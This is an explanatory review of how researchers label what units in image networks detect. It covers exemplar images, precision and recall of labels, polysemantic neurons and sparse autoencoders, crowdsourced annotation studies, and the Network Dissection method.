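# Naming what neural network units detect: human-verified visual concepts, their cost and reliability, and their replacement by multimodal models

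## Units, concepts and what a label claims

A neural network that recognises images performs a long series of simple calculations, using numbers set by training. No programmer decides which part of the network will respond to wheels, fur or lamps, so researchers have to find out afterwards by running images through it and recording what its parts do. They usually study a *unit*, a component such as a neuron or a convolutional channel whose response they can read as a number or a map. If the images that activate a unit most strongly share something nameable, researchers can give the unit a *concept label*, a word or short phrase for what activates it. *Visual concept grounding* means tying a unit to a nameable visual concept using images that show the concept.

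Labels like these serve as an index to a network. A researcher can use them to look up which units respond to lamps, or to notice that a bedroom classifier relies heavily on a single lamp unit. The index's usefulness depends on the accuracy of its labels, though, and a one-word label leaves much unclear about what would make it correct.

### A channel that responds to lamps

A convolutional channel about halfway through an image classifier applies the same small filter at every position of a grid covering the image and outputs one number per position. Each number is an *activation*, which measures how strongly the unit, here the channel, responds to one region. On a 14 × 14 grid, the 196 activations form the channel's *activation map* for that image. When the map is enlarged to cover a photograph of a bedroom, for example, the high values might fall on the bedside lamp, with values near zero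 over the bed and the carpet.

To rank whole images, the researcher has to reduce the 196 numbers to one, usually their maximum or their mean. This choice affects which images rank highest. A street at night with one small, bright lantern ranks higher when the maximum is used, while a close-up of a lampshade that fills the frame ranks higher with the mean.

The researcher runs a set of images, say 50,000, through the network. This is the *probing set*. The fifteen images that activate the channel most are its *exemplars*. All fifteen show lamps, so the researcher labels the channel "lamps".

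The label depends partly on the probing set. If the set contained no lamps, the channel would still have fifteen strongest images. They might show mushrooms and parasols, and a careful person would then call the channel a mushroom unit.

### Inspection by experts, and the substitute

The older way to find out what a unit does is *manual inspection*, in which a researcher studies the unit's images, visualisations and connections. Olah and colleagues set the pattern in *Zoom In* (2020), a study of Google's image classifier InceptionV1. They looked at exemplars, computed synthetic images that maximise a unit's activation, tried test images they had made themselves, and read the weights that connect a unit to the layers before and after it. From the weights, they could show that one car detector draws on earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels, and that windows raise its activation when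 they are high in the region and wheels when they are low. This explains how the network builds a car detector, and other people can check each part of the explanation.

Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the same methods to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. One of its units responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. They also showed that sticking a handwritten note saying "iPod" on an apple can make the model classify the apple as an iPod, which a glance at a few exemplars would not have revealed.

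This work is slow because each unit needs its own experiments, run by someone who can read weights, and a network has thousands of units. Researchers also tend to write up the units that prove worth the effort. Even experts misread units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata says he now thinks that he and Chris Olah misread a circuit they found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. The circuit became the standard picture of how networks pack concepts together, although it was the only one of its kind they published and the only one he ever saw.

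The limit on coverage has started to loosen. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments on a language model's neurons and write the descriptions. For most of the time that people have labelled vision units, however, they have covered whole networks by collecting less information about each unit. Someone with no training in the field looks at the exemplars and writes down what they share, or confirms a proposed name, without seeing the weights or running experiments. The result is a short label, such as "lamps", that leaves out what an expert would have added about how the network builds the unit, where the unit fails and what later layers do with it.

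### Three readings of "this unit detects lamps"

A short label invites people to read more into it than anyone has checked. "This unit detects lamps" can mean any of the following:

- **Precision.** The images that strongly activate the unit mostly show lamps.
- **Recall.** Most images of lamps strongly activate the unit.
- **Use.** Later layers treat the unit's output as evidence of a lamp, so that changing the output changes what the network concludes about lamps.

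A channel can have high precision and low recall. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 probing images show a lamp, and count an activation as strong if it is among the channel's top 250. If 200 of those 250 images show lamps, precision is 80%, which suggests a lamp detector. But the channel has missed the other 800 lamp images, so recall is only 20%. Perhaps it responds only to pleated fabric shades with the light on. The fifteen exemplars would look the same if the channel detected every lamp in the set.

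A name based on a channel's exemplars supports only the precision reading, and only for the strongest activations. Fifteen images out of 50,000 are the top 0.03%. Even there the name may be wrong. Fifteen photographs of lit lamps also show a warm glow against a darker wall, and the exemplars don't settle whether the channel responds to the lamps or the glow.

Tests on a unit's inputs can't show whether the network uses its output. The direct test is to set the channel's map to zero and see whether the network's score for "table lamp" falls. It won't fall if later layers give the output no weight. Cammarata makes a similar argument against the old car circuit, that the car feature does spread into the dog neurons but no later neuron recovers it from the combination, so the network was never storing cars there.

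Conversely, a unit's exemplars can look incoherent even though its effect on the output makes sense. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Some of the texts that activate the neuron are about hacking and others are about scripture, and an existing automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John". Its effect on the output, however, is quite easy to name. A vision channel could work the same way, responding to lamps and mushrooms while later layers use its activation as a signal for a dome on a stem.

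### Units that respond to several things

Often no single name fits all of a unit's exemplars. Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* when it responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example, cited in Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the Alignment Forum post *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that single neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, and several later groups found vision neurons that fire on unrelated concepts.

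The leading explanation for polysemanticity has been *superposition*. A layer with 512 neurons can have only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts appear in any one image, a network can give each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction with only slight interference between them. It can then represent more concepts than it has neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. People often use "superposition" and "polysemanticity" interchangeably, which the same post warns against. A network with enough neurons for all its concepts could still have polysemantic neurons if the concepts lay along perpendicular directions that did not line up with the neurons.

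If the concepts lie along directions and not in neurons, the obvious move is to look for the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that does this. It takes the list of a layer's activations at one position, $x$, and turns it into a much longer list $f$, then tries to rebuild $x$ from $f$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity in $f$, so that only a few of its entries, the *latents*, are above zero at any time. Ideally, a channel that responds to both lamps and dogs is replaced by one latent for lamps and another for dogs. Each latent outputs a number for each region, just as a channel does, so it has exemplars and people can name it in the same way. The three readings of a label also apply to latents.

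Anthropic first got this to work on a small one-layer language model. Anthropic (2024) then scaled it up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models at the time, and many researchers moved from labelling neurons to labelling latents. The drawback is that they are studying an approximation of the network. Researchers commonly average scores over all the latents, but these averages are often too coarse to show whether an autoencoder has captured something the network learned or a pattern that would also appear in a network with random weights.

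### The 2026 dispute over single neurons

In 2023 Anthropic wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", and most of the field worked on that assumption for three years. In October 2026 Cammarata, who had helped establish this view and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published his essay arguing against it.

His argument starts with vision. The team had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, and he attributed this to faulty architecture and weak tools. When he retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, at the same size and on the same data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered coarser concepts, with one neuron for cars in general where a large network has several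 for particular kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis predicts that the small versions would have combined unrelated concepts instead.

According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He attributes much of the remaining mix of responses to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

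Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in these models can have positive or negative activations, and the two signs can mean different things. He acknowledges that the estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing.

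He has reason to be careful, because earlier figures of this sort vary widely. He cites his own 2023 project at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. The post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 35% of the neurons in a language model, and for 60% after a change to the network's activation function that may have made other features harder to find. Differences between the models explain part of the spread, but the measures differ too much for the figures to show a trend.

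Other work from 2026 points Cammarata's way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis for describing a language model's computation as the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges and colleagues, in the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on each pass, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. A second model, with nothing but the written description of a neuron to go on, could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. (Random text is an easy foil. Passages that nearly fit the description would make a harder one.)

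They also found that a neuron has most of its influence in roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range. This gives some support to labeling units from strong activations, though less than it may seem. If the lamp channel behaved similarly, its influential ranges would cover 3,000 of the 50,000 images, 1,500 at each end, and the exemplars are only the top fifteen.

Shone and Dunlap, writing from Anthropic in November, also largely agree with Cammarata. They accept that neurons often fire on unrelated inputs, but they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once to the model's output in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

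Several researchers are unpersuaded. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, treat widespread polysemanticity as the basic obstacle to interpreting single neurons in language models. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not greatly change the overall picture. He also objected that the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

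*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a little-known group, inneratom-ai (2026), gives the most concrete reply so far. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token, or piece of text, to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This doesn't contradict the 90% estimate, which the group has yet to test, because a neuron can have one clear role and still be one of 286,000 that matter for the next token. But even with a full set of good labels, a single prediction could be very hard to follow.

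The choice of data is also disputed. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) replied to Goodfire that interpretability was always meant to explain and anticipate behaviour nobody expected, including behaviour outside the training data. Probing sets in vision research have the same problem, because they can only show how a unit responds to the images in them.

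Some of this disagreement is about what a label means. Liu and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic because of what it responds to, while Shone and Dunlap look at what it contributes, and both can be right about the "John" neuron. The rest of the disagreement is factual, and for vision the evidence is thin. It rests mainly on Cammarata's retrained networks and his own judgement of them, in an essay he labels a working hypothesis. Tigges and colleagues, who include his co-author on the companion paper, grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers were still messy, so whatever the cause, anyone labelling that network will find exemplars that no single name covers.

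## Showing images to annotators and collecting names

People who name units from their exemplars mostly follow the same routine. They run the probing set through the network, rank the images by how strongly each one activates the unit, and mark the part of each top image that activates it. They then show these images to several annotators, ask what the images have in common, and combine the answers into one label. A different choice at any of these steps can change the name. For example, the same lamp channel could be named "lamps", "bedside tables" or "warm light".

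### Sixty images and three questions

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, applied the routine to two networks with the same design. One was trained on 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted by the object in each picture. The other was trained on 2.4 million photographs labelled only by the kind of place they showed, such as a bedroom or an art gallery. The researchers suspected that the scene network had learned to detect objects anyway. When they removed as much of each bedroom photograph as they could while the network still classified it as a bedroom, the bed remained 87% of the time.

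Before asking annotators for names, researchers had to work out which part of each image a unit was responding to. The activation map locates the response but doesn't show how much of the surrounding image affects it. In the last convolutional stage of these networks, a single activation can in principle depend on a square 195 pixels wide, which is most of the image.

The researchers covered a small piece of the image with a random patch of 11 × 11 pixels, ran the altered image through the network and recorded how much the unit's activation changed. They repeated this, moving the patch three pixels at a time, to produce about 5,000 altered copies of each photograph. If the activation changes a lot when the patch hides the lampshade and hardly at all when it hides the carpet, the unit is responding to the lampshade. They centred the maps of these changes on the point of strongest activation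 and averaged them over the unit's top images to find the typical region the unit depends on. In the last stage of the scene network, this region was about 72 pixels wide.

They used these regions to segment the 60 images that activated each unit most, and showed the segments to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers answered three questions about each unit:

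1. What is the common theme? They answered in their own words, with "car", "blue" or "vertical lines" as the sort of answer the researchers had in mind.
2. Which of the images don't fit the theme?
3. What kind of concept is it? They chose between a simple element or colour, a material or texture, a region or surface, an object part, an object and a scene.

The researchers also included three images with strongly negative scores for the unit, and workers couldn't submit the task unless they marked all three as misfits. This check catches people who click through without looking. It does little to catch an attentive worker who settles on the wrong theme, because images so different from the rest stand out under almost any theme.

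A unit's precision is the share of its top images that fit the name a worker gives it. If a worker writes "lamps" and marks nine of the 60 images as misfits, precision is 51/60, or 85%. Zhou and colleagues set the cut-off at 75%, and around 60% of the units in each layer passed. A unit that fails can still be meaningful. One with lamps in half of its top images and mushrooms in the other half would fail, however cleanly it responded to both. The test is fairly easy to pass, because it covers only the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly, and the same worker chooses the name and marks the misfits.

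Among the units that passed, those in early layers mostly responded to colours and simple elements, while those in later layers responded more often to objects and scenes. The scene network had more object units than the ImageNet network, although it was trained without object labels. Of the 256 units in its last convolutional stage, 15 detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, while 115 didn't detect objects. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

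Each of the six lamp units responded to a different type of lamp. A worker who saw only one unit's images could correctly name it "lamps", but using that name for all six would leave a researcher unable to tell them apart.

### Twenty thousand units, three sentences each

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) collected MILANNOTATIONS to train a captioning model for units. It is the largest collection of human-written names for vision units in this line of work. It covers 20,272 units from seven networks: four image classifiers, two image generators, and one vision transformer (a network that treats an image as a sequence of patches) trained without labels.

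For each unit, they took the 15 images that activated it most and highlighted the regions where its activation was above its own 99th percentile. This takes much less computation than sliding a patch over every picture, because the activation map already gives the unit's activation at each location. The lamp channel has 196 activations for each of 50,000 images, or 9.8 million in all. Its threshold would be the value that only 98,000 of them exceed, and an annotator would see highlighting wherever the activation in one of the 15 images is above that value.

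Three people described each unit, for a total of about 60,000 descriptions. They had to summarise in one sentence everything inside the highlighted regions, and the instructions warned that the regions might show "several different things". This warning matters for polysemantic units because someone who expects a single theme will look for one instead of writing "dog faces and cupcakes".

To take part, workers needed at least 100 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of at least 95%. They also had to pass a short test in which they picked the best description for two units from a network outside the collection. They had up to an hour for each unit but took about 30 seconds. At that speed, the whole collection takes roughly 500 hours of work, with about two seconds spent on each image.

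The three annotators didn't agree closely. Hernandez and colleagues compared their sentences using BERTScore, which uses a language model to match each word in one sentence to the word in the other that is most similar in context. Identical sentences score 1. Unrelated sentences score around 0 on the usual rescaled version, which the values here suggest was used. Average agreement ranged from 0.17 for a ResNet152 classifier to 0.27 for AlexNet, an older and smaller classifier, both trained on the same scenes.

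These numbers are hard to interpret on their own because the score falls whenever people use different words, even if they saw the same thing. For example, "bedside lights" and "lamps on nightstands" describe the same pictures in different words. The differences between networks are more informative. Hernandez and colleagues attribute them to some networks having clearer exemplars than others.

### How many images, how much of each, and in whose words

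The number of images in a set varies a lot between studies, and a small set can miss some of what a channel detects. Suppose a fifth of the images that strongly activate a channel show mushrooms and the rest show lamps. If the exemplars are a fair sample of these, a set of five has a 33% chance of containing no mushrooms (0.8⁵). With 15 images the chance is 3.5%, and with 60 it is practically zero. But larger sets take longer to look through, and they reach further down the ranking, where the theme may be weaker. The calculation is also optimistic, because if lamps activate the channel even slightly more than mushrooms do, the top of the ranking may be all lamps, and only a longer list will include a mushroom.

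Deciding how much of each image to show is harder. People shown a whole photograph tend to name its main subject. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Nearly all of its exemplars would show birds, along with beaks, claws and blue sky, and nothing in them would single out the feathers. Cropping or masking the images helps, because an annotator who sees only the wing is more likely to write "feathers".

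But cropping can also remove context that annotators need to name a unit correctly. Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit in a scene classifier that is active on patches of grass near animals and inactive on grass without animals nearby. Crops of the active patches would show only grass. The safest display is probably the whole image with the region highlighted, along with instructions that let annotators mention the context. The MILANNOTATIONS annotators saw highlighted regions but were instructed to describe what was inside them, which makes an answer like "grass" more likely.

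In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) showed 21 people the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on bird photographs, with five images per latent. A 4 × 4 grid over each image marked the activation in every cell as low, medium or high. This gives people more information than a mask does, but it is slow. Participants took 25 minutes on average for two latents, including a second task in which they predicted the scores for new images. The researchers dropped five participants whose answers were missing or too vague to use, such as "an object part". Most of the other 16 found the themes, which were branches and water.

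Zhou and colleagues let workers write whatever they liked, because they thought a list of permitted words could bias the workers or hide an interesting property. To count how many units detected each object, they then had to match the workers' words by hand to the categories of a labelled image collection. Their third question was a compromise, in which workers chose one of six fixed kinds for what they had freely named. The free descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS average only four and a half words, but they use 4,597 different words in total.

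A fixed list makes answers easy to compare, but annotators can't pick a concept that isn't on it, and they may still disagree. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines a well-known set of bird photographs for which annotators answered fixed questions about attributes such as bill colour and wing shape. Their answers for single photographs matched the labels that earlier work had assigned to the whole species only about 82–84% of the time. Some of that gap reflects real differences in what the photographs show, since a bird facing the camera hides its back. Excluding answers that annotators had marked as uncertain barely changed the figure, so asking people how sure they are does little to filter out mismatches.

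### Natural or synthesised images

A researcher can compute an image for the unit instead of showing photographs. The program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. In principle this solves the feather problem, because the process favors a beak or a blue sky only if the unit responds to it. Olah's group relied heavily on such images when inspecting units manually.

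*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether example images help people predict what activates a channel of InceptionV1. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the channel and nine from the opposite extreme, which were either photographs or synthesised pictures. They then had to pick which of two new photographs, taken from the extreme ends of the ranking, strongly activates the channel. They did not have to name what it detects. In occasional attention checks, one of the "new" images was a copy of a reference image.

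In the first experiment, ten people who knew this kind of network judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% with synthesised images (chance was 50%). They were also more confident with photographs, and nearly four seconds faster on the answers they got right.

People answered correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthesised images, although the photographs were meant to be a simple baseline for the synthesised images to beat. If people either know the answer or guess at random between two options, the share of answers they know is twice the accuracy minus one. This doubles the gap, to 84% with photographs and 64% with synthesised images.

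A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, varied the reference images shown. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy fell to 73% for a photograph and about 65% for a synthesised image. Adding more images helped, and so did adding the least activating ones. With nine strongly activating and nine least activating images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images. Several participants said that the least activating images were important to their decisions. This is a reason to show them to people who write names too. Neither of the two large naming efforts did so, apart from the three planted misfits.

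Borowski and colleagues also found no significant difference between experts and lay people, so it seems reasonable to give this kind of task to people who know nothing about neural networks, at least when the images are at the extremes.

Zimmermann and colleagues took the same task to Mechanical Turk, with 767 units from nine networks and 30 people per unit. Their screening was much stricter than for MILANNOTATIONS. Workers needed 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. The researchers threw out the responses of people who missed more than one of five easy check questions, who finished implausibly fast or who nearly always picked the image in the same position. Of 133,310 trials, 76,000 survived. (About a fifth of the rejected ones failed only because the worker had taken part before.)

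With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time, whichever network the units came from. They did worse with synthesised images on every network where these were tried, including one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, which many had expected to produce clearer images. Units in newer and larger networks were no easier to interpret than those in GoogLeNet (InceptionV1), which is almost a decade older.

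The harder version of the task gave more worrying results for anyone who wants to name units. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the reference images but drew the two test images from slightly less extreme places in the ranking. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but accuracy with photographs dropped sharply, and with synthesised images it fell almost to chance. Activations tailed off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, which is evidence against the explanation that the less extreme images belong to a different behaviour of the unit that the references never showed. The units that people read best in the easy version did not reliably stay readable in the harder one. People can therefore learn enough from the exemplars to recognise more exemplars while having only a loose idea of what else the unit does.

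There is also some evidence that synthesised images mislead because the network processes them differently from photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) synthesised images for the output units of InceptionV1, where the correct label is known, and compared the network activity they caused with the activity caused by real photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, activity for a synthesised "cat" resembled activity for cat photographs about as little as activity for photographs of unrelated things did. They advise researchers to use synthesised images to explore ideas, not to confirm them, and to look at natural images alongside them. Photographs are therefore the sensible default for collecting names. A synthesised image can still give a researcher the idea that a unit responds to feathers rather than birds, as long as someone then checks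 the idea on photographs.

### Why annotators give different names

The best evidence on disagreement between annotators comes from a study with five of them, *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2018). It attached a small extra network to a classifier of bird species, which compressed 4,096 units into five features per species with almost no loss of accuracy. The annotators named these features rather than the original units. For each of 12 species, an annotator saw photographs with the responsible regions highlighted, all on one screen and without any indication of which feature had produced which highlight. They could group the highlights as they saw fit, name the groups and leave out whatever made no sense.

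The five annotators left out roughly 20–40% of the highlights for most species. Some highlights fell on the edge of the picture or on a patch of background, and others made sense but had too few similar highlights to form a group. The annotators mostly agreed on which highlights to name. Most often all five named a highlight, and the next most common outcome was that none did.

The annotators agreed less on what to call things. For each pair of annotators, the researchers matched groups one-to-one to maximise overlap, and 78% of the highlights that both people had named fell into matched groups. This rose to 91% when one person's group could match several of the other's. The names on the one-to-one matches were equivalent only 57% of the time, ranging from 30% for the green-tailed towhee to 98% for the red-winged blackbird. When names also counted as compatible if one included the other,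 compatibility was 97.8%.

That last figure uses a loose standard, because it counts "wing" as compatible with "wing and eye". But it suggests that most of the disagreement was about specificity. For example, one annotator had separate groups for "open wing" and "body" where another had a single group called "wing". One annotator's "eye" corresponded to another's "head", "eye" and "head and wing".

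Specific descriptions seem to help people recognise images that don't activate a latent. In the experiment by Chiaburu and colleagues, six of the 20 test images didn't activate the latent. The seven of 16 participants who recognised all or nearly all of these had written the more detailed descriptions. With a description like "Background/tree", it is unclear whether a picture of leaves should count. However, detailed descriptions can also be wrong, and the experiment covered only 16 people and two latents.

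Annotators who mark which images don't fit their own name for a unit, as Zhou's workers did, have a mild incentive to choose a vague name. If 44 of a unit's 60 images show lamps and another 12 show candles or lit windows, the name "lamps" has a precision of 73% and the unit fails the cut-off, but it passes with the name "lights", which has a precision of 93%.

Annotators also tend to name the object when the unit responds to a texture, a colour or the surroundings. One participant, shown the latent for branches, guessed that it might relate to the bird's habitat or size. Every picture contained a bird, which drew people's attention.

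It is hard to say how often this happens. In MILANNOTATIONS, people used more adjectives for units close to the input. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, adjectives made up 24% of the words for the first layer and 10% for the fifth. So annotators will describe colours and textures when the highlighted regions contain little else. They may fail to do so for a texture unit in a late layer, whose exemplars are full of objects, but we can't tell from these counts whether that happens.

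Texture names are also harder to check. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well multimodal models justify their answers with visual evidence, had three people review each annotation. They agreed 77.8% of the time on whether an annotation was right, and found low-level visual properties and evidence from the whole scene more ambiguous than the rest. A team that wants texture names should at least include some as examples in its instructions, as Zhou's group seems to have done with "blue" and "vertical lines".

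Annotators' knowledge of neural networks made no difference in the prediction task, but their knowledge of the subject can affect the names they give. The bird annotators weren't required to be birdwatchers, and one of them used the proper term "crown" for one species but wrote "nose" and "end of the white body" for another. Three of the 12 species were terns, which look much alike. A birdwatcher might notice that a feature responds to the shaggy crest of the elegant tern, where someone else would write "head". Both names are true, but only "shaggy crest" explains how the feature could help distinguish that species from the common tern. The problem is presumably worse for medical scans, where a lay annotator may have no word for what the highlighted regions share.

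People can find a theme in almost any set of images. If the probing set consists of photographs of rooms, 15 images picked at random will nearly all contain furniture, so an annotator can truthfully write "furniture" for a unit that responds to nothing in particular. Asking "what do these have in common?" strongly encourages such answers.

The bird study suggests how much variation can be hidden by allowing only one name per feature. Its annotators could give different names to a feature's highlights, and on average an annotator's most common name for a feature covered only about half of them. Some of this variation comes from fine distinctions, such as "eye" versus "head", and some probably comes from features that respond to several parts of the bird. If the same people had seen one feature at a time and been asked for its theme, many would presumably have found one.

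Several inexpensive precautions can reduce the risk that annotators name a concept the unit doesn't detect. Researchers can give annotators an explicit option to say that the images share nothing. Showing the least activating images next to the exemplars rules out themes that run through the whole probing set, because those themes will appear in both groups. The most direct check is to include some sets of random images without telling the annotators. If they produce confident names for 30% of the random sets, a confident name for a real unit is weak evidence by itself.

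### Turning several answers into one label

Three annotators might name the lamp channel "lamps", "bedside lamps" and "warm light". If only identical names count as a match, none of them agree. If a broader name also matches a narrower one it includes, two of the three agree on "lamps".

Hernandez and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all three sentences, which suits training data but not an index that people want to search. In most other cases, somebody has to choose between a broad name and a narrow one, and voting doesn't account for the consequences of that choice. In the earlier example, 200 of the 250 images that strongly activate this channel show lamps, and the probing set contains 1,000 lamp images. Suppose that 150 of those 200 images show bedside lamps, and that the probing set contains 200 bedside lamp images in total.

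| Label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| "lamps" | 200/250 = 80% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| "bedside lamps" | 150/250 = 60% | 150/200 = 75% |

The broad name fits more of the exemplars, so annotators who see only exemplars will tend to prefer it. But it also covers 800 lamps that the channel ignores, and the narrow name is much more accurate for lamps in general. The broad name is more useful for finding every unit involved with lamps, while the narrow one may be more useful for predicting when the channel will respond. It makes sense to record both, along with how many people gave each.

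"Warm light" is a different kind of disagreement because it is neither broader nor narrower than the other two answers. Outvoting it would be a mistake, since the exemplars fit both descriptions. More annotators looking at the same pictures couldn't settle whether the channel responds to lamps or to warm light, but testing it on photographs of unlit lamps and of sunsets could.

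## Matching units to images that people have already labelled

A name that annotators write applies to one unit in one network. The 60,000 descriptions in MILANNOTATIONS took roughly 500 hours of work, and anyone who trains a new network has to start again. If people mark where things are in the images instead, they only have to do it once, because a program can then compare those marks with the activations of any number of units.

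*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the procedure that later work in this line builds on. The procedure treats a unit as a crude tool for outlining one kind of thing in a picture, and labels the unit with the concept its outlines fit best.

### From an activation map to a label

The labelled images come from Broden, a collection that combines five existing datasets. It covers 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These add up to more than Broden's total of 1,197 classes, presumably because some words fall into more than one category. Most examples have outlines accurate to the pixel, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A program assigned the colour labels. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

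The matching works as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record each unit's activation map.
2. For each unit $k$, find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting every position in every image. For a lamp channel with 9.8 million activations, this is the value that 49,000 of them exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation.
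4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. This gives the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$, for image $x$.
5. Compare the mask with the labelled region $L_c(x)$ for every concept $c$, adding up pixels over the whole dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

6. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

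Suppose the images contain 600 million pixels. The lamp channel's masks cover 0.5% of them, or 3 million. Lamps cover 2 million pixels, of which 200,000 fall inside the masks. The union is 3 + 2 − 0.2 = 4.8 million pixels, so IoU is 0.2/4.8, or about 0.042, which is high enough for the channel to count as a lamp detector. Yet 93% of the area it highlights isn't lamp, and it misses 90% of the lamp area.

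The cut-off is therefore a very loose standard for a good description, but it is still well above chance. Three million pixels picked at random would include only about 10,000 lamp pixels, an IoU of 0.002. Passing is decent evidence that the channel has something to do with lamps.

A low IoU can also understate how useful a unit is, because a coarse activation map rarely follows an object's outline. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe an airplane unit in a scene classifier with an IoU of only 9%. When they used the unit's peak activation to separate airplane photographs from photographs of other objects, it reached 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. (They used a slightly different version of the method, with a threshold at the top 1%.)

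The fixed threshold also penalises very common concepts. If grey covers 20% of all pixels, a unit whose mask covers 0.5% of pixels, all of them grey, has an IoU of only 0.5/20, or 0.025, which is below the required 0.04. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable. A threshold of 0.04 is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, which was their main purpose, but it is little help in deciding whether to trust one unit's label.

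### Where people accepted the labels

To check the labels, the researchers used AlexNet trained on scenes, whose units already had human-written names from the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues. They kept the units whose names raters had accepted. They then showed raters 15 highlighted images per unit with a word or phrase and asked whether it described most of the highlighted patches. The raters didn't know whether a person or the program had supplied the word or phrase.

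| Layer | Units with an accepted human name | Human names accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

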